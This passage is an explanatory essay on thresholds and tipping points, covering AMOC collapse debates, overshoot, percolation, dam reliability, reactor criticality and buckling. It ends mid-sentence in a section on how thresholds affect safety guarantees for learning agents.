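In June 2026, 61 researchers from 11 countries met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, whether it has done so before and whether it will. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), the report of the meeting, is a useful check on any single study.

The participants broadly agreed that human-caused warming will weaken the circulation. They also agreed that about 20 years of direct measurements is too short a record to show that the weakening has begun. Keating cites a study that found a decline of about 1 Sv per decade between 2004 and 2023, but natural variation is large enough to hide such a trend or produce a similar one. The participants considered statistical early warning signals not yet fit for real-world use.

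The participants were less confident about the distant past than many earlier writers. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had described several abrupt switches between strong and weak circulation. The participants thought that the circulation almost certainly changed in strength and structure during the cold periods of the distant past, but that the evidence for a total collapse is weaker than scientists once believed. Past collapses would be the most direct evidence that the real ocean, and not only a model of it, can tip.

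The most contentious question is whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) has weakened since about 1850. Much of the argument concerns a patch of the North Atlantic that has cooled while the rest of the world has warmed. A weaker AMOC would explain the patch, but changes in winds, clouds or air pollution might also explain it.

They also disagreed about whether the AMOC can or will tip under realistic emissions. Most found it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, a more cautious position than Dijkstra's, but they still disagreed about how likely it is to move from one state to another. The report recommends testing this by raising carbon dioxide in models instead of adding fresh water, since warming may slow the current mainly by preventing the ocean from losing heat. Van Westen and colleagues raised carbon dioxide, but in a model that also had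 a large amount of fresh water added, so their experiment only partly meets the recommendation.

Some of the public disagreement comes from the word "collapse". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has medium confidence that no abrupt collapse will happen before 2100. Keating describes a 2025 study that ran models beyond 2100 and found a shutdown after that date in 67% of runs with very high emissions and 25% with low emissions. Both can be right because, as Van Westen told Keating, a simulated current might still carry 12 Sv in 2100 although its collapse was already under way.

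### Delay and overshoot

The effect of crossing a threshold can appear long after the crossing. In the cubic model, if x starts at the edge, −0.577, and r rises to 0.01 above 0.385 and stays there, x takes about 12 units of time to reach zero. If r exceeds 0.385 by only 0.0001, x takes about 120. An excess 100 times smaller makes the delay ten times longer because the system moves slowly past the place where its stable state used to be.

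Ice sheets collapse slowly even when warming far exceeds their threshold. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the shortest possible collapse at about 500 years for West Antarctica and 1,000 for Greenland. Their best estimate for West Antarctica is 2,000 years. At an even rate of loss, only 5% of that ice would disappear in the first century, so an agent that judged its safety by visible ice loss would see little sign of danger for generations.

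The same slowness leaves time to turn back. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, studied what happens if warming passes a threshold for a while and then settles at 1.5 °C. For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, the system avoids tipping if

χ < 16 × τ² / t²,

where t is the time spent above the threshold and τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance at 1.5 °C. The size of the overshoot, χ, is the peak excess divided by the distance from 1.5 °C to the threshold.

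If the threshold is 4 °C, the final temperature is 1.5 °C and τ is 100 years, a peak of 5 °C gives χ = 0.4, and the system can spend up to about 630 years above the threshold without tipping. A peak of 6 °C gives χ = 0.8 and reduces the limit to about 450 years. Halving the time above the threshold allows an overshoot four times as high.

A small overshoot of a tipping threshold can do more lasting damage than a larger one if it lasts longer. In a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) with a threshold of 4 °C, a 1 °C overshoot that took about 3,500 years to settle permanently cut the flow from 9 Sv to 2 Sv. A 2 °C overshoot that settled in 1,150 years weakened the flow badly, but it recovered. The more dangerous of two warming paths can also differ between tipping elements. In models of a polar ice cap and the Amazon rainforest, a peak of 3.5 °C that settled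 after 350 years destroyed the ice cap, but the forest survived. A peak of 5 °C that settled after 120 years killed the forest, which responds much faster, but the ice cap survived.

The exact durations are not very reliable, because Ritchie and colleagues used very simple models and chose the thresholds themselves. In their model, an ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C survives a peak of 3 °C if the temperature settles within 400 years, whereas Armstrong McKay and colleagues think the real ice sheets could probably withstand an overshoot of 1.5 °C only for decades.

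For the AMOC, the allowance may be smaller still. Ritchie and colleagues assumed that fresh water increases in step with global temperature, which leaves out the slow changes in evaporation and sea ice that protected the circulation in the 1,750-year run. In van Westen and colleagues' faster runs, the collapse began at about half the 4 °C threshold that Ritchie and colleagues assumed. Van Westen has warned that even a temporary overshoot could start a collapse that cooling the planet again would not simply undo.

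## Whether the jumps are real or only steep

The equations physicists use for these hazards rarely contain a jump. If the forces on a system vary smoothly, its state at any fixed later time also varies smoothly with its starting point. A finite Lipschitz constant L therefore usually exists, even near a tipping point, and the best argument for smooth risk models starts from this fact.

In the cubic model of a climate tipping element, dx/dt = r + x − x³, with r at 0, systems that start on either side of x = 0 end up in opposite states, −1 and 1. This is a true jump only if the systems have unlimited time, because the gap between two that start close together grows at most by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. As with chain reactions near k = 1, L therefore grows with time. It is about 150 after 5 units, 22,000 after 10 and 490 million after 20. Two systems that start at −0.000001 and 0.000001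 are still only 0.04 apart after 10 units, but almost 2 apart after 20.

### When a large L is still useful

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so L gives no information about how much the risk differs between situations further apart than 1/L. Within that distance, an agent that accepts an extra risk of ε can move a distance of ε/L. This helps only if the agent can measure and control its position more finely than ε/L.

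The reservoir agent accepted an extra risk of 0.005. If its gauge is accurate to 1 cm, L must be below 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 per metre to be useful, but the dam needed an L of about 2.

A large L also requires more testing. With an L of 2, the agent can generalise only 2.5 mm in each direction, so it needs 200 tested levels to cover one metre. At roughly 3,000 accident-free trials per level, that is 600,000 trials. If the risk varies just as steeply with a second input, such as the wetness of the soil, the number of tested situations rises from 200 to more than 60,000.

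### Explosive percolation

Even very large experiments can fail to show whether a change is a jump or a steep slope. An example comes from percolation, the study of how points join into clusters as links form between them. If the links are contacts that can spread a disease, the largest cluster is the largest outbreak that one case can cause.

When the links are random, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points until there are half as many links as points. After that, its share grows continuously, at first by about 4 percentage points for each extra link per 100 points, so an L of 4 is enough.

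In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas suggested drawing two random links at each step and adding only one of them. The "product rule" is to multiply the sizes of the two clusters each link would join and add the link with the smaller product. This delays the growth of large clusters. In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer presented simulations that seemed to show a jump when a large cluster finally formed. By their figures, adding two million links to a network of a billion points would raise the largest cluster from at most about 32,000 points to at least 500 million. The apparent jump became known as explosive percolation.

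Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, simulated a similar rule with two billion points, but even that was too few to settle whether the jump was real. They then studied equations for an infinitely large network and found that the largest cluster's share grows roughly as δ to the power 1/18, where δ is the number of links per point beyond the threshold. This curve is continuous but vertical at the threshold, so no finite L fits. In a network of 10¹⁸ points, the first link past the threshold would already give a cluster with about 10% of the points.

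Their argument relied on assumptions and was not a proof. In *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved that there is no jump under the product rule or any other rule that chooses among a fixed number of random points at each step. A jump would require a large share of the points to stay in medium-sized clusters until just before it happened. But sometimes all the points the rule can choose from are in those clusters, so it has to join two of them. This happens often enough that a large cluster forms too early for a jump.

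A jump is possible if the number of candidate links grows with the network, however slowly. *Explosive Phenomena in Complex Networks* (2019) gives the example of growth proportional to the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of points, which is only about 3.7 for 10¹⁸ points. Whether explosive percolation is a jump therefore depends on what happens in infinitely large networks. The proof of continuity is little help to someone managing a real network, because a few more links can still make a huge difference.

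### An uncertain threshold gives a smooth risk

A second argument for smooth models applies even if the jump is real. Suppose water above the crest always destroys the dam, but the designer does not know exactly how high the crest is. The best estimate is 8.4 m, with errors that follow a bell curve. The probability of failure at a given water level is then the probability that the crest is lower than that level, and this probability rises smoothly as the water level increases.

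| Water level | Probability of failure if the standard deviation is 0.5 m | Probability of failure if the standard deviation is 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 m | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 8.0 m | 21% | Practically zero |
| 8.3 m | 42% | 2.3% |
| 8.4 m | 50% | 50% |
| 8.5 m | 58% | 97.7% |

The steepest slope is 0.40 divided by the standard deviation. It is 0.80 per metre for a standard deviation of 0.5 m and 8.0 per metre for 0.05 m, so better knowledge makes the model less smooth. (Private information has the same effect on bank runs in Goldstein and Pauzner's global game.)

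Better knowledge makes L larger, but it also lets an agent safely store more water. An agent that tolerates a risk of 0.006 has to keep the water below 7.14 m if the standard deviation is 0.5 m, but can let it rise to 8.27 m if the standard deviation is 0.05 m. A small L may therefore mean only that the designer knows very little.

### Fragility curves

Engineers use the same idea for earthquakes. A common formula for a fragility curve is

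P(failure) = Φ(ln(a/m) / β),

where a is the strength of the shaking, m is the strength at which failure is as likely as not, β is the spread and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The logarithm makes equal percentage changes in shaking count equally.

If m is 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity, and β is 0.32, the probability of failure is 1% at 0.48 g, 10% at 0.66 g and 50% at 1 g. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% takes about 1.4 times as much shaking, as in the IAEA's account of ordinary earthquake damage.

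The spread usually has two sources. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can differ in length and rhythm, so one may break a pump that the other spares. Engineers may also have misjudged the strength of the pump. If these sources are independent, their spreads combine as

β = √(β_R² + β_U²),

where β_R is the spread from differences between earthquakes and β_U is the spread from ignorance about the pump. With a β_R of 0.20 and a β_U of 0.25, the total is 0.32. If tests revealed the pump's strength exactly, only the 0.20 would remain, and the step from 1% to 10% would take only 1.23 times as much shaking.

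Engineers call randomness "aleatory" and ignorance "epistemic". In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The two are often mixed. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, and engineers are also uncertain about its statistics because they estimate them from limited records.

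A single fragility curve combines both kinds of uncertainty. That is harmless for a decision about one earthquake, but it can be badly misleading when a system faces the same hazard repeatedly.

### A thousand days at the same level

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a reservoir's water level is above the threshold at which its dam fails. If the threshold is fixed and failure is immediate, a dam that survives the first day will survive the next 999 at the same water level. If the threshold instead varies randomly from day to day, the dam faces a new 1% risk each day.

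| Days at the same level | Chance of survival with a fixed threshold | Chance of survival with a new draw each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

Both columns begin with the same risk at the same water level, so a risk curve for a single day cannot distinguish them. Plaut and colleagues multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which is correct because each chance assumes that no catastrophe has happened before. With a fixed threshold, that chance is 0.99 on the first day and 1 on every later day, so a designer who uses 0.99 every day mistakes uncertainty about where the threshold is for a new random risk each day.

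The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent that assumes a fixed threshold will conclude from 100 safe days that the level is safe. But if the dam faces a new 1% risk of failure each day, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 days, and the risk on the next day is still 1%.

Engineers can avoid both mistakes by calculating reliability over a whole period. A tutorial from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) defines this as the probability that a structure's strength exceeds its load at every moment of the period. The calculation has to include how strength and load at one moment relate to their values at the next.

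Some structures also weaken with each exposure. Pol, Kanning and colleagues model one case in *Time-dependent reliability analysis of flood defenses under cumulative internal erosion*, in which water erodes a small channel, or pipe, through the ground under a flood defence. The pipe can grow during one flood and continue growing in the next. Surviving a flood is some evidence that the defence is strong, but the flood may also have weakened it.

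For a slow system such as an ice sheet, 1,000 days without visible change would hardly lower a 1% estimate of the chance that warming had already passed the threshold.

The same mistake can affect many sites. Suppose 100 dams are built from one drawing that has a 1% chance of showing the crest too high. The expected number of failures is one, whether the dams share this risk or face independent risks of 1% each. With independent risks, there is a 63% chance that at least one dam fails, but almost no chance that all 100 do. With the shared risk, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all do.

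### Small steps upward

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next metre, and the dam fails as soon as the water reaches it. An agent that raises the water one centimetre at a time takes a greater risk with each step, even though the steps are equally small. The first step carries a 1% risk. After 50 successful steps, the threshold must be in the remaining 50 cm, so the next step carries a 2% risk. The risk is 10% after 90 successful steps and 100% after 99.

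An agent judging by its own record would conclude the opposite. A standard rule for estimating a probability from past trials adds one imagined success and one imagined failure to the record. After 90 successes and no failures, it gives a risk of 1/92, or about 1%. The actual risk is nine times as high, and the estimate is too low because the trials took place at different levels.

Smaller steps do not by themselves reduce the total risk. Raising the water by half a metre carries a 50% risk whether the agent does it in one step or 50. Small steps help if something measurable changes before the failure, such as the bow of a loaded column, and the agent stops in time.

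After a series of safe steps, the estimated risk of the next one depends on what the designer believed beforehand about where the threshold lies. If the designer considered every point in a known range equally likely, the risk rises with each further step. If the designer's uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, the risk stays constant, and if the threshold could plausibly be ten or a hundred times further away, the risk can fall. The record of safe steps cannot show which of these beliefs is right.

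### Do ecosystems have thresholds?

Scientists also sometimes claim thresholds too readily. In 2020, nine researchers looked for thresholds in 36 sets of results from earlier meta-analyses, which combine many experiments or field observations. The sets held 4,601 measurements in total of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. Each measurement compared a disturbed ecosystem with an undisturbed one, for example by dividing plant growth with added fertiliser by growth without it.

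If ecosystems often cross thresholds, their responses should vary more under stronger pressure, because some will have crossed and others will not. The responses might also fall into two separate groups. The researchers tested for both patterns and for any change at all.

| Test | Data sets that showed the pattern |
|---|---|
| The response changes with the pressure | 23 of 36 |
| The spread of responses changes sharply | 8 of 36 |
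| The responses fall into separate groups | 0 of 36 |

Only three of the eight changes in spread looked like a new kind of response above a threshold. These were the responses of mammals to land use, corals to warming and microbes to fertiliser. In most of the other data sets, responses grew gradually or showed no clear trend. Some ecosystems responded strongly even to weak pressure.

These tests can miss thresholds, which weakens the result. When the researchers tried them on artificial data with built-in thresholds, moderate noise hid the separate groups. Combining data can also hide thresholds. If 100 lakes each change abruptly, but at different levels of pollution, their average response will be gradual, just as uncertainty about the height of a dam's crest produces a smooth risk curve. The study is therefore good evidence that a smooth model often describes the average response to a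 pressure, but it does little to show that any particular lake is safe from an abrupt change.

Four other scientists made a similar objection in 2021. They pointed to well-documented thresholds in individual ecosystems and argued that people can act on a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, people who knew that a shared resource had a threshold took care not to cross it.

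The original researchers replied that participants in those experiments had been told that a threshold existed, which managers of real ecosystems rarely know. They also suspected publication bias, since a study that finds no threshold is hard to publish on its own. They warned that official limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at or above the recommended maximum. Neither side denied that some ecosystems have thresholds, but they disagreed about how common thresholds are and how useful the idea is to managers.

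### Loose talk of tipping points

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, make a similar complaint about climate science. They point out that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, although most no longer regard it as one. They also object that people often mistake the 1.5 °C limit, a political target, for a physical threshold. They recommend that scientists state separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

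In some climate models, the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses in some runs but not in others, even though greenhouse gases follow the same path. Kopp and colleagues conclude that, in such cases, no single level of warming or emissions can be the threshold. If the circulation collapsed in 30 of 100 such runs, the 30% would describe both the behaviour of the modelled climate and scientists' uncertainty about it. This supports a smooth risk model better than the example of the uncertain dam crest does, because knowing more about the threshold would not turn the slope back into a jump.

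Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, agree that the usual definitions of a tipping point are too loose, but they would rather repair the idea than abandon it. They compare it to catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that became popular in the 1970s and lost credibility after people applied it too freely. They argue that abruptness is a poor test, since a system can change abruptly just because its surroundings did. Failure to recover promptly is also a poor test, since even a system with no tipping point can lag behind a change in conditions.

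One proposed definition of a tipping event compares a system's behaviour with that of a linear model, in which the response is proportional to the cause. The event must depart from the linear prediction, settle into a new pattern for at least as long as the change took, and result from a positive feedback. This definition does not require a jump, and slow or reversible changes can qualify.

### A cliff edge within the measurement error

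Some apparent cliff edges remain under stricter tests. In *Investigation of the Applicability of the System Reliability Analysis Method*, Ryzhov, Svitelman and colleagues (2026) studied computer simulations of QUENCH-06, an experiment that reproduced part of a severe reactor accident. The experimenters overheated a bundle of rods like those in a pressurised water reactor and then flooded it with water.

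The simulations used many slightly different inputs, all within the uncertainty of the experiment's measurements. In some of them, the bundle was damaged far more and melted extensively. Ryzhov and colleagues sorted the results by outcome and calculated which inputs best explained the difference. Most of the difference came from uncertainty in the measured electric power used to heat the bundle. A plausible mechanism is the self-heating reaction between steam and hot metal that also occurred at Fukushima.

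The finding comes from simulations and does not establish whether the change is a true jump or a very steep slope. The difference would not have helped an operator, because the power readings were not accurate enough to show which side of the cliff edge the bundle was on. Averaging the simulations would also be misleading, because the average could describe a moderately damaged bundle even if few or none of the simulations produced one.

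## Whether a threshold can be located before it is crossed

Approaching a threshold in small steps is safer only if something measurable changes along the way. In nuclear fuel and in a slender column, a measurable quantity changes according to a law simple enough for engineers to extrapolate to the threshold without reaching it. Climate scientists have tried to do the same for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), with much less success.

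### Counting neutrons

Even a shut-down reactor contains a few neutrons, and the fuel multiplies them. Suppose a source supplies 100 neutrons per generation and the multiplication factor, k, is 0.6. Each batch of 100 leads to 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22. In the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook, the overlapping batches add up to a steady 250 after about ten generations. In general, the fuel multiplies the source by

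M = 1 / (1 − k).

M is 10 when k is 0.90, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. It has no finite value at k = 1, so a graph of M gets steeper and steeper without showing where the threshold is. But 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls in a straight line to zero at k = 1. Operators divide the initial count rate by the present count rate, and because this ratio also reaches zero at k = 1, they don't need to know how strong the source is.

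If each batch of fuel raises k by the same amount, a batch that doubles the neutron count has halved the gap between k and 1, so the next batch would make the reactor critical.

In the handbook's example, operators pull control rods out of a reactor two inches at a time. The values in the last column below come from extending a straight line through the latest two readings.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count divided by present count | Predicted critical position (inches) |
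|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

From 4 inches onwards the prediction hardly changes, though the reactor is still far from critical. The prediction at 2 inches is badly wrong because the ends of the rods sit where there are few neutrons, so pulling them out the first two inches has little effect. An operator who trusted that prediction and pulled the rods three-quarters of the way to 22 inches would have gone well past the threshold. Training notes from BME (2020), a technical university in Budapest, therefore tell operators to add only a small fraction of the predicted remaining fuel before measuring again.

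The line can bend for other reasons, and according to *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments*, a Los Alamos conference paper, it is usually a curve. If the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, a straight extrapolation puts the threshold too close, which is safe. If it steepens, the extrapolation puts the threshold too far away. One cause of the bending is that nuclear material emits some neutrons of its own, which contribute more to the chain reaction from some positions than from others. Equal pieces of material can therefore have unequal effects on the count.

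After each step, the neutron count takes a minute or two to settle, and longer near k = 1. An operator who reads it too early gets a low count, which is dangerous because it makes the threshold look further away than it is. Students at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia check their estimates by removing the neutron source. The count then dies away if the reactor is subcritical and keeps rising if it is supercritical.

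This method avoids the problem of a steep risk function because operators extrapolate 1 − k rather than the risk, and 1 − k changes smoothly all the way to the threshold.

### The Southwell plot

A loaded column also provides a straight line. Suppose its middle is already bowed by a small distance Q₀ and its buckling load is Pₑ. A load P bends it by a further

δ = Q₀ × (P/Pₑ) / (1 − P/Pₑ).

Teaching notes from Duke University rearrange this as

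δ/P = δ/Pₑ + Q₀/Pₑ.

An engineer who plots δ/P against δ, where δ is how far a column bends under a load P, gets a straight line with a slope of 1/Pₑ, where Pₑ is the buckling load. For example, if a column bends by 2 mm under 50 kilonewtons (kN) and by 3 mm under 60 kN, δ/P rises from 0.04 to 0.05 while δ rises by 1 mm. The slope is 0.01, so the buckling load is 100 kN, which the engineer has found without loading the column beyond 60% of it. The line also gives the column's original bow, which is 2 mm.

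The method is named after Richard Southwell, who published it in 1932. *Determination of the buckling critical load*, a review of the technique, notes that Ayrton and Perry had developed it in 1886.

Small measurement errors matter most at low loads. Spencer and Walker (1975), in *Critique of Southwell plots with proposals for alternative methods*, warn that a gauge that does not start at exactly zero can seriously distort the result. If the gauge in the example reads 0.5 mm too high throughout, the estimated buckling load becomes 120 kN, which is 20% too high. With readings at 70 and 80 kN, the same faulty gauge would give about 103 kN. The engineer can get a better estimate only by taking readings at loads closer to the threshold.

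The formula also assumes that the column bows in a single arch and stays elastic. A real column may bend permanently at a load well below Pₑ. In plates and frames, the plot can overestimate or underestimate the critical load, depending on how the structure behaves once it starts to buckle. The plot is least reliable for thin shells, which can fail far below the ideal load.

### Critical slowing down

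Neutron counts settle slowly near k = 1 because a fraction k of any disturbance remains after each generation. The disturbance halves in about 7 generations when k is 0.90 but takes about 69 when k is 0.99. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, and scientists call this critical slowing down.

The cubic model of a climate tipping element, dx/dt = r + x − x³, shows why. Let x* be the lower stable state and y a small displacement from it. Then

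dy/dt = −a × y, where a = 3x*² − 1.

The recovery rate, a, is the share of the displacement that disappears per unit of time. It is 2 when r is 0 and x* is −1. As r rises towards 0.385, where the stable state vanishes, x* moves to −0.577 and a falls to zero.

Nobody can push an ocean current aside and time its return, but the weather disturbs it constantly. Random disturbances of strength σ add σ² to the variance (the average squared displacement) per unit of time, while recovery removes 2a times the variance. The two balance when

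variance = σ² / (2a).

Slower recovery therefore causes larger swings and makes the system's state at one moment more closely resemble its state a little later. The correlation between states a time t apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−at).

| r | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance compared with r = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
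| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

The square of the recovery rate falls almost in a straight line as r increases, much like 1/M. A line through its values at r = 0 and r = 0.2 reaches zero at r = 0.353, fairly close to the true threshold of 0.385. Attempts to predict when a tipping element will tip are based on this kind of extrapolation. A scientist with a real record must also assume that r is rising steadily and that the disturbances are not changing. If the weather becomes more variable, the variance rises even though the system is as stable as before.

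### The claims for the Atlantic

Boers (2021), in *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, looked for slowing down in eight indirect measures of the AMOC, four based on sea-surface temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. Boers estimated variance, autocorrelation and the recovery rate, the last with a method that allows for changes in the disturbances. Almost all the signals were statistically significant. The recovery rate fell from close to 1 to close to 0 over a century, which Boers interpreted as a possible "almost complete stability loss".

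Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the AMOC would reach a tipping point. They used the temperature of the ocean south of Greenland minus twice the global average sea-surface temperature, and assumed that the AMOC had been moving steadily towards a bifurcation since 1924. In 2025 they corrected errors in their code, which moved the estimate by eight years to 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

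The predicted tipping date depends heavily on the assumed equation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted a quadratic equation that has a tipping point whatever numbers go into it. In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a cubic equation that allows either a tipping point or a smooth decline. The cubic equation fitted the same record at least as well and predicted a smooth decline.

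They then used the cubic equation to generate 1,000 artificial records of an AMOC that never tips. When they applied the original method to these records, it still produced tipping dates clustered around the middle of this century.

Morr and colleagues also found that the confidence interval was too narrow. In one test on simulated data with a true tipping date of 3924, the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained that date. The original method penalised small values of one parameter. Without this penalty, the interval for the real data runs from 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with improved code. Other temperature data sets gave dates spread over thousands of years.

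These criticisms concern the estimated date of collapse. Morr and colleagues do not dispute that the AMOC could collapse or that it may already have lost stability. Their group includes Boers, who reported the loss of stability in 2021.

### The evidence in 2026

MacGilchrist and colleagues report that the experts who met in June 2026 did not yet trust statistical early warning signals in the real world, because the signals can give false alarms and are not informative enough without an understanding of the physical system behind them.

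In *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (*PLOS Climate*, 7 October 2026), Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues tested for one kind of false alarm. If something other than the AMOC can cause critical slowing down in sea-surface temperatures, it should sometimes do so in climate models. The team examined 133 simulations of 1850 to 2014, from 27 models. From each they took the AMOC's strength at two latitudes and a sea-surface index, the temperature south of Greenland minus the global average.

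They measured trends in the recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation of each of these 399 series. They counted a trend as significant if no more than 5% of randomised versions of the same series had one as large. With 133 simulations, about seven should pass this test by chance for any one combination of index and indicator.

No model showed critical slowing down in the sea-surface index, although the observed index does. Most models did not show it in the strength of the AMOC either, but a few individual simulations did.

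The paper, which Boers (2026) co-wrote, concludes from this mismatch that the AMOC in the models is not losing stability over this period. It also concludes that the slowing down in the real ocean is probably a sign of a change in the real AMOC, possibly a loss of stability, because no other process in the models produces slowing down in the index.

This second conclusion requires at least some of the models to represent all the other relevant processes well, and they might be missing something that affects real temperatures. The simulations also have complete data, whereas ships took few measurements in the 19th century. Filling the gaps in the ship records tends to pull temperatures towards the average, so the recorded variance can rise just because later measurements are more plentiful. Comparing the records with complete simulations cannot rule out this kind of false alarm.

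The study also could not test whether slowing down would reveal that a real tipping point was approaching, because no model's AMOC collapses before 2100. Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this in an earlier version, where they neither confirmed nor rejected slowing down as a way to detect a coming collapse.

Bivalve shells provide a record that does not depend on ships. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (2025) reports that the shells show a recent loss of stability in the region, which supports the observed signal. But it also reports a loss of stability in the early 20th century, when the AMOC did not collapse.

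### Hazards that give no such warning

A bank run driven by beliefs can begin without any gradual change in the bank, so measuring its assets and debts cannot show how close a run is. Surveys of depositors might help, but publishing a worrying result could start a run, since every depositor would know that the others had seen it.

Random disturbances can tip a system even if its recovery rate has not changed. If r stays at 0 in the cubic model, variance and autocorrelation stay constant, but a large enough disturbance still carries the system across the boundary. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give an example of a system moving towards a bifurcation. The average wait for a disturbance large enough to tip it is about 340,000 years when the bifurcation is 60 years away, but only 47 years when it is 20 years away. With 50 years of data, scientists could not detect the rise in variance more than 60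 years before the bifurcation, and by 20 years before it, the system might tip at any time.

Brittle materials can also break with almost no change beforehand. A sheet of glass bends in proportion to the load until a crack suddenly runs through it. The stress it can withstand depends on its longest crack, and a crack four times as long halves that stress. Yet even a crack that weakens the sheet this much may be too small to make it noticeably more flexible.

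An inspector who finds and measures a crack can calculate the breaking stress. This isn't possible when nobody has measured the flaw, as with the loose sand inside the Edenville Dam.

### What a useful warning requires

Locating a threshold in advance requires measuring the right variable. Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so studies of longer periods rely on substitutes such as sea-surface temperature. The estimated tipping date depends heavily on the substitute. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average temperature once instead of twice, their estimate moved from 2065 to 2123. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all.

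*Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) proposes measuring a physical cause of collapse instead of relying on statistical signals. The proposed measure is the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. In the paper's simulated collapse, this quantity reached a minimum before the AMOC tipped, whereas the statistical signals depended on which part of the record was analysed.

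Extrapolation also requires the correct law for how the measured quantity changes near the threshold. Physicists know why 1/M falls to zero at k = 1, and they have confirmed it in many reactor start-ups. Nobody has observed the modern AMOC tip, and it may not have a tipping point. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) warmed a climate model by up to 10 °C. The AMOC weakened roughly in proportion to the temperature, enough to count as collapsed by common definitions, and recovered promptly when the model cooled. If the real AMOC behaves this way, a method that assumes a tipping point would predict a tipping date even though the AMOC would not tip.

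Even if the AMOC has a tipping point, the position of that point may depend on how fast the climate warms, as it did in the 2026 simulations by van Westen and colleagues. Forecasting the threshold would therefore also require forecasting emissions.

Finally, the warning must leave enough time to stop before the threshold is crossed. A reactor operator can push the rods back in, and an engineer can take the load off a column. For the AMOC, both the measurement and the response take far longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

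A physical precursor might be visible sooner. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites could easily detect such a shift. It is unknown whether cutting emissions at that point would still prevent the collapse, because the fresh water in the simulation kept increasing.

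## What thresholds do to safety guarantees for learning agents

A safety guarantee for a learning agent is a proof that the agent will stay safe, or nearly as safe as its mentor, if certain assumptions hold. Most of these proofs assume that some quantity varies smoothly. In work on safe exploration, that quantity is a measurable safety feature, such as the distance between a drone and a wall. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead assume that the probability of catastrophe varies smoothly. A threshold can break this second assumption while the first still holds. As the drone approaches the wall, the distance shrinks gradually, but the probability of a crash may go from 0 to 1 in the last millimetre.

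### Expanding a safe set

Engineers often have to tune a robot's control settings on the real machine, where a bad setting can wreck it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes a tuning algorithm that tries only settings it can show to be safe. Safety can be measured, for example, by the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle during a test run.

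Suppose that with the present setting a drone stays at least 12 cm from a wall, after allowing for measurement error. It must stay at least 10 cm away. The Lipschitz constant L is 4, so changing the setting by one unit changes the distance by at most 4 cm. The agent can safely try any setting within

(12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5

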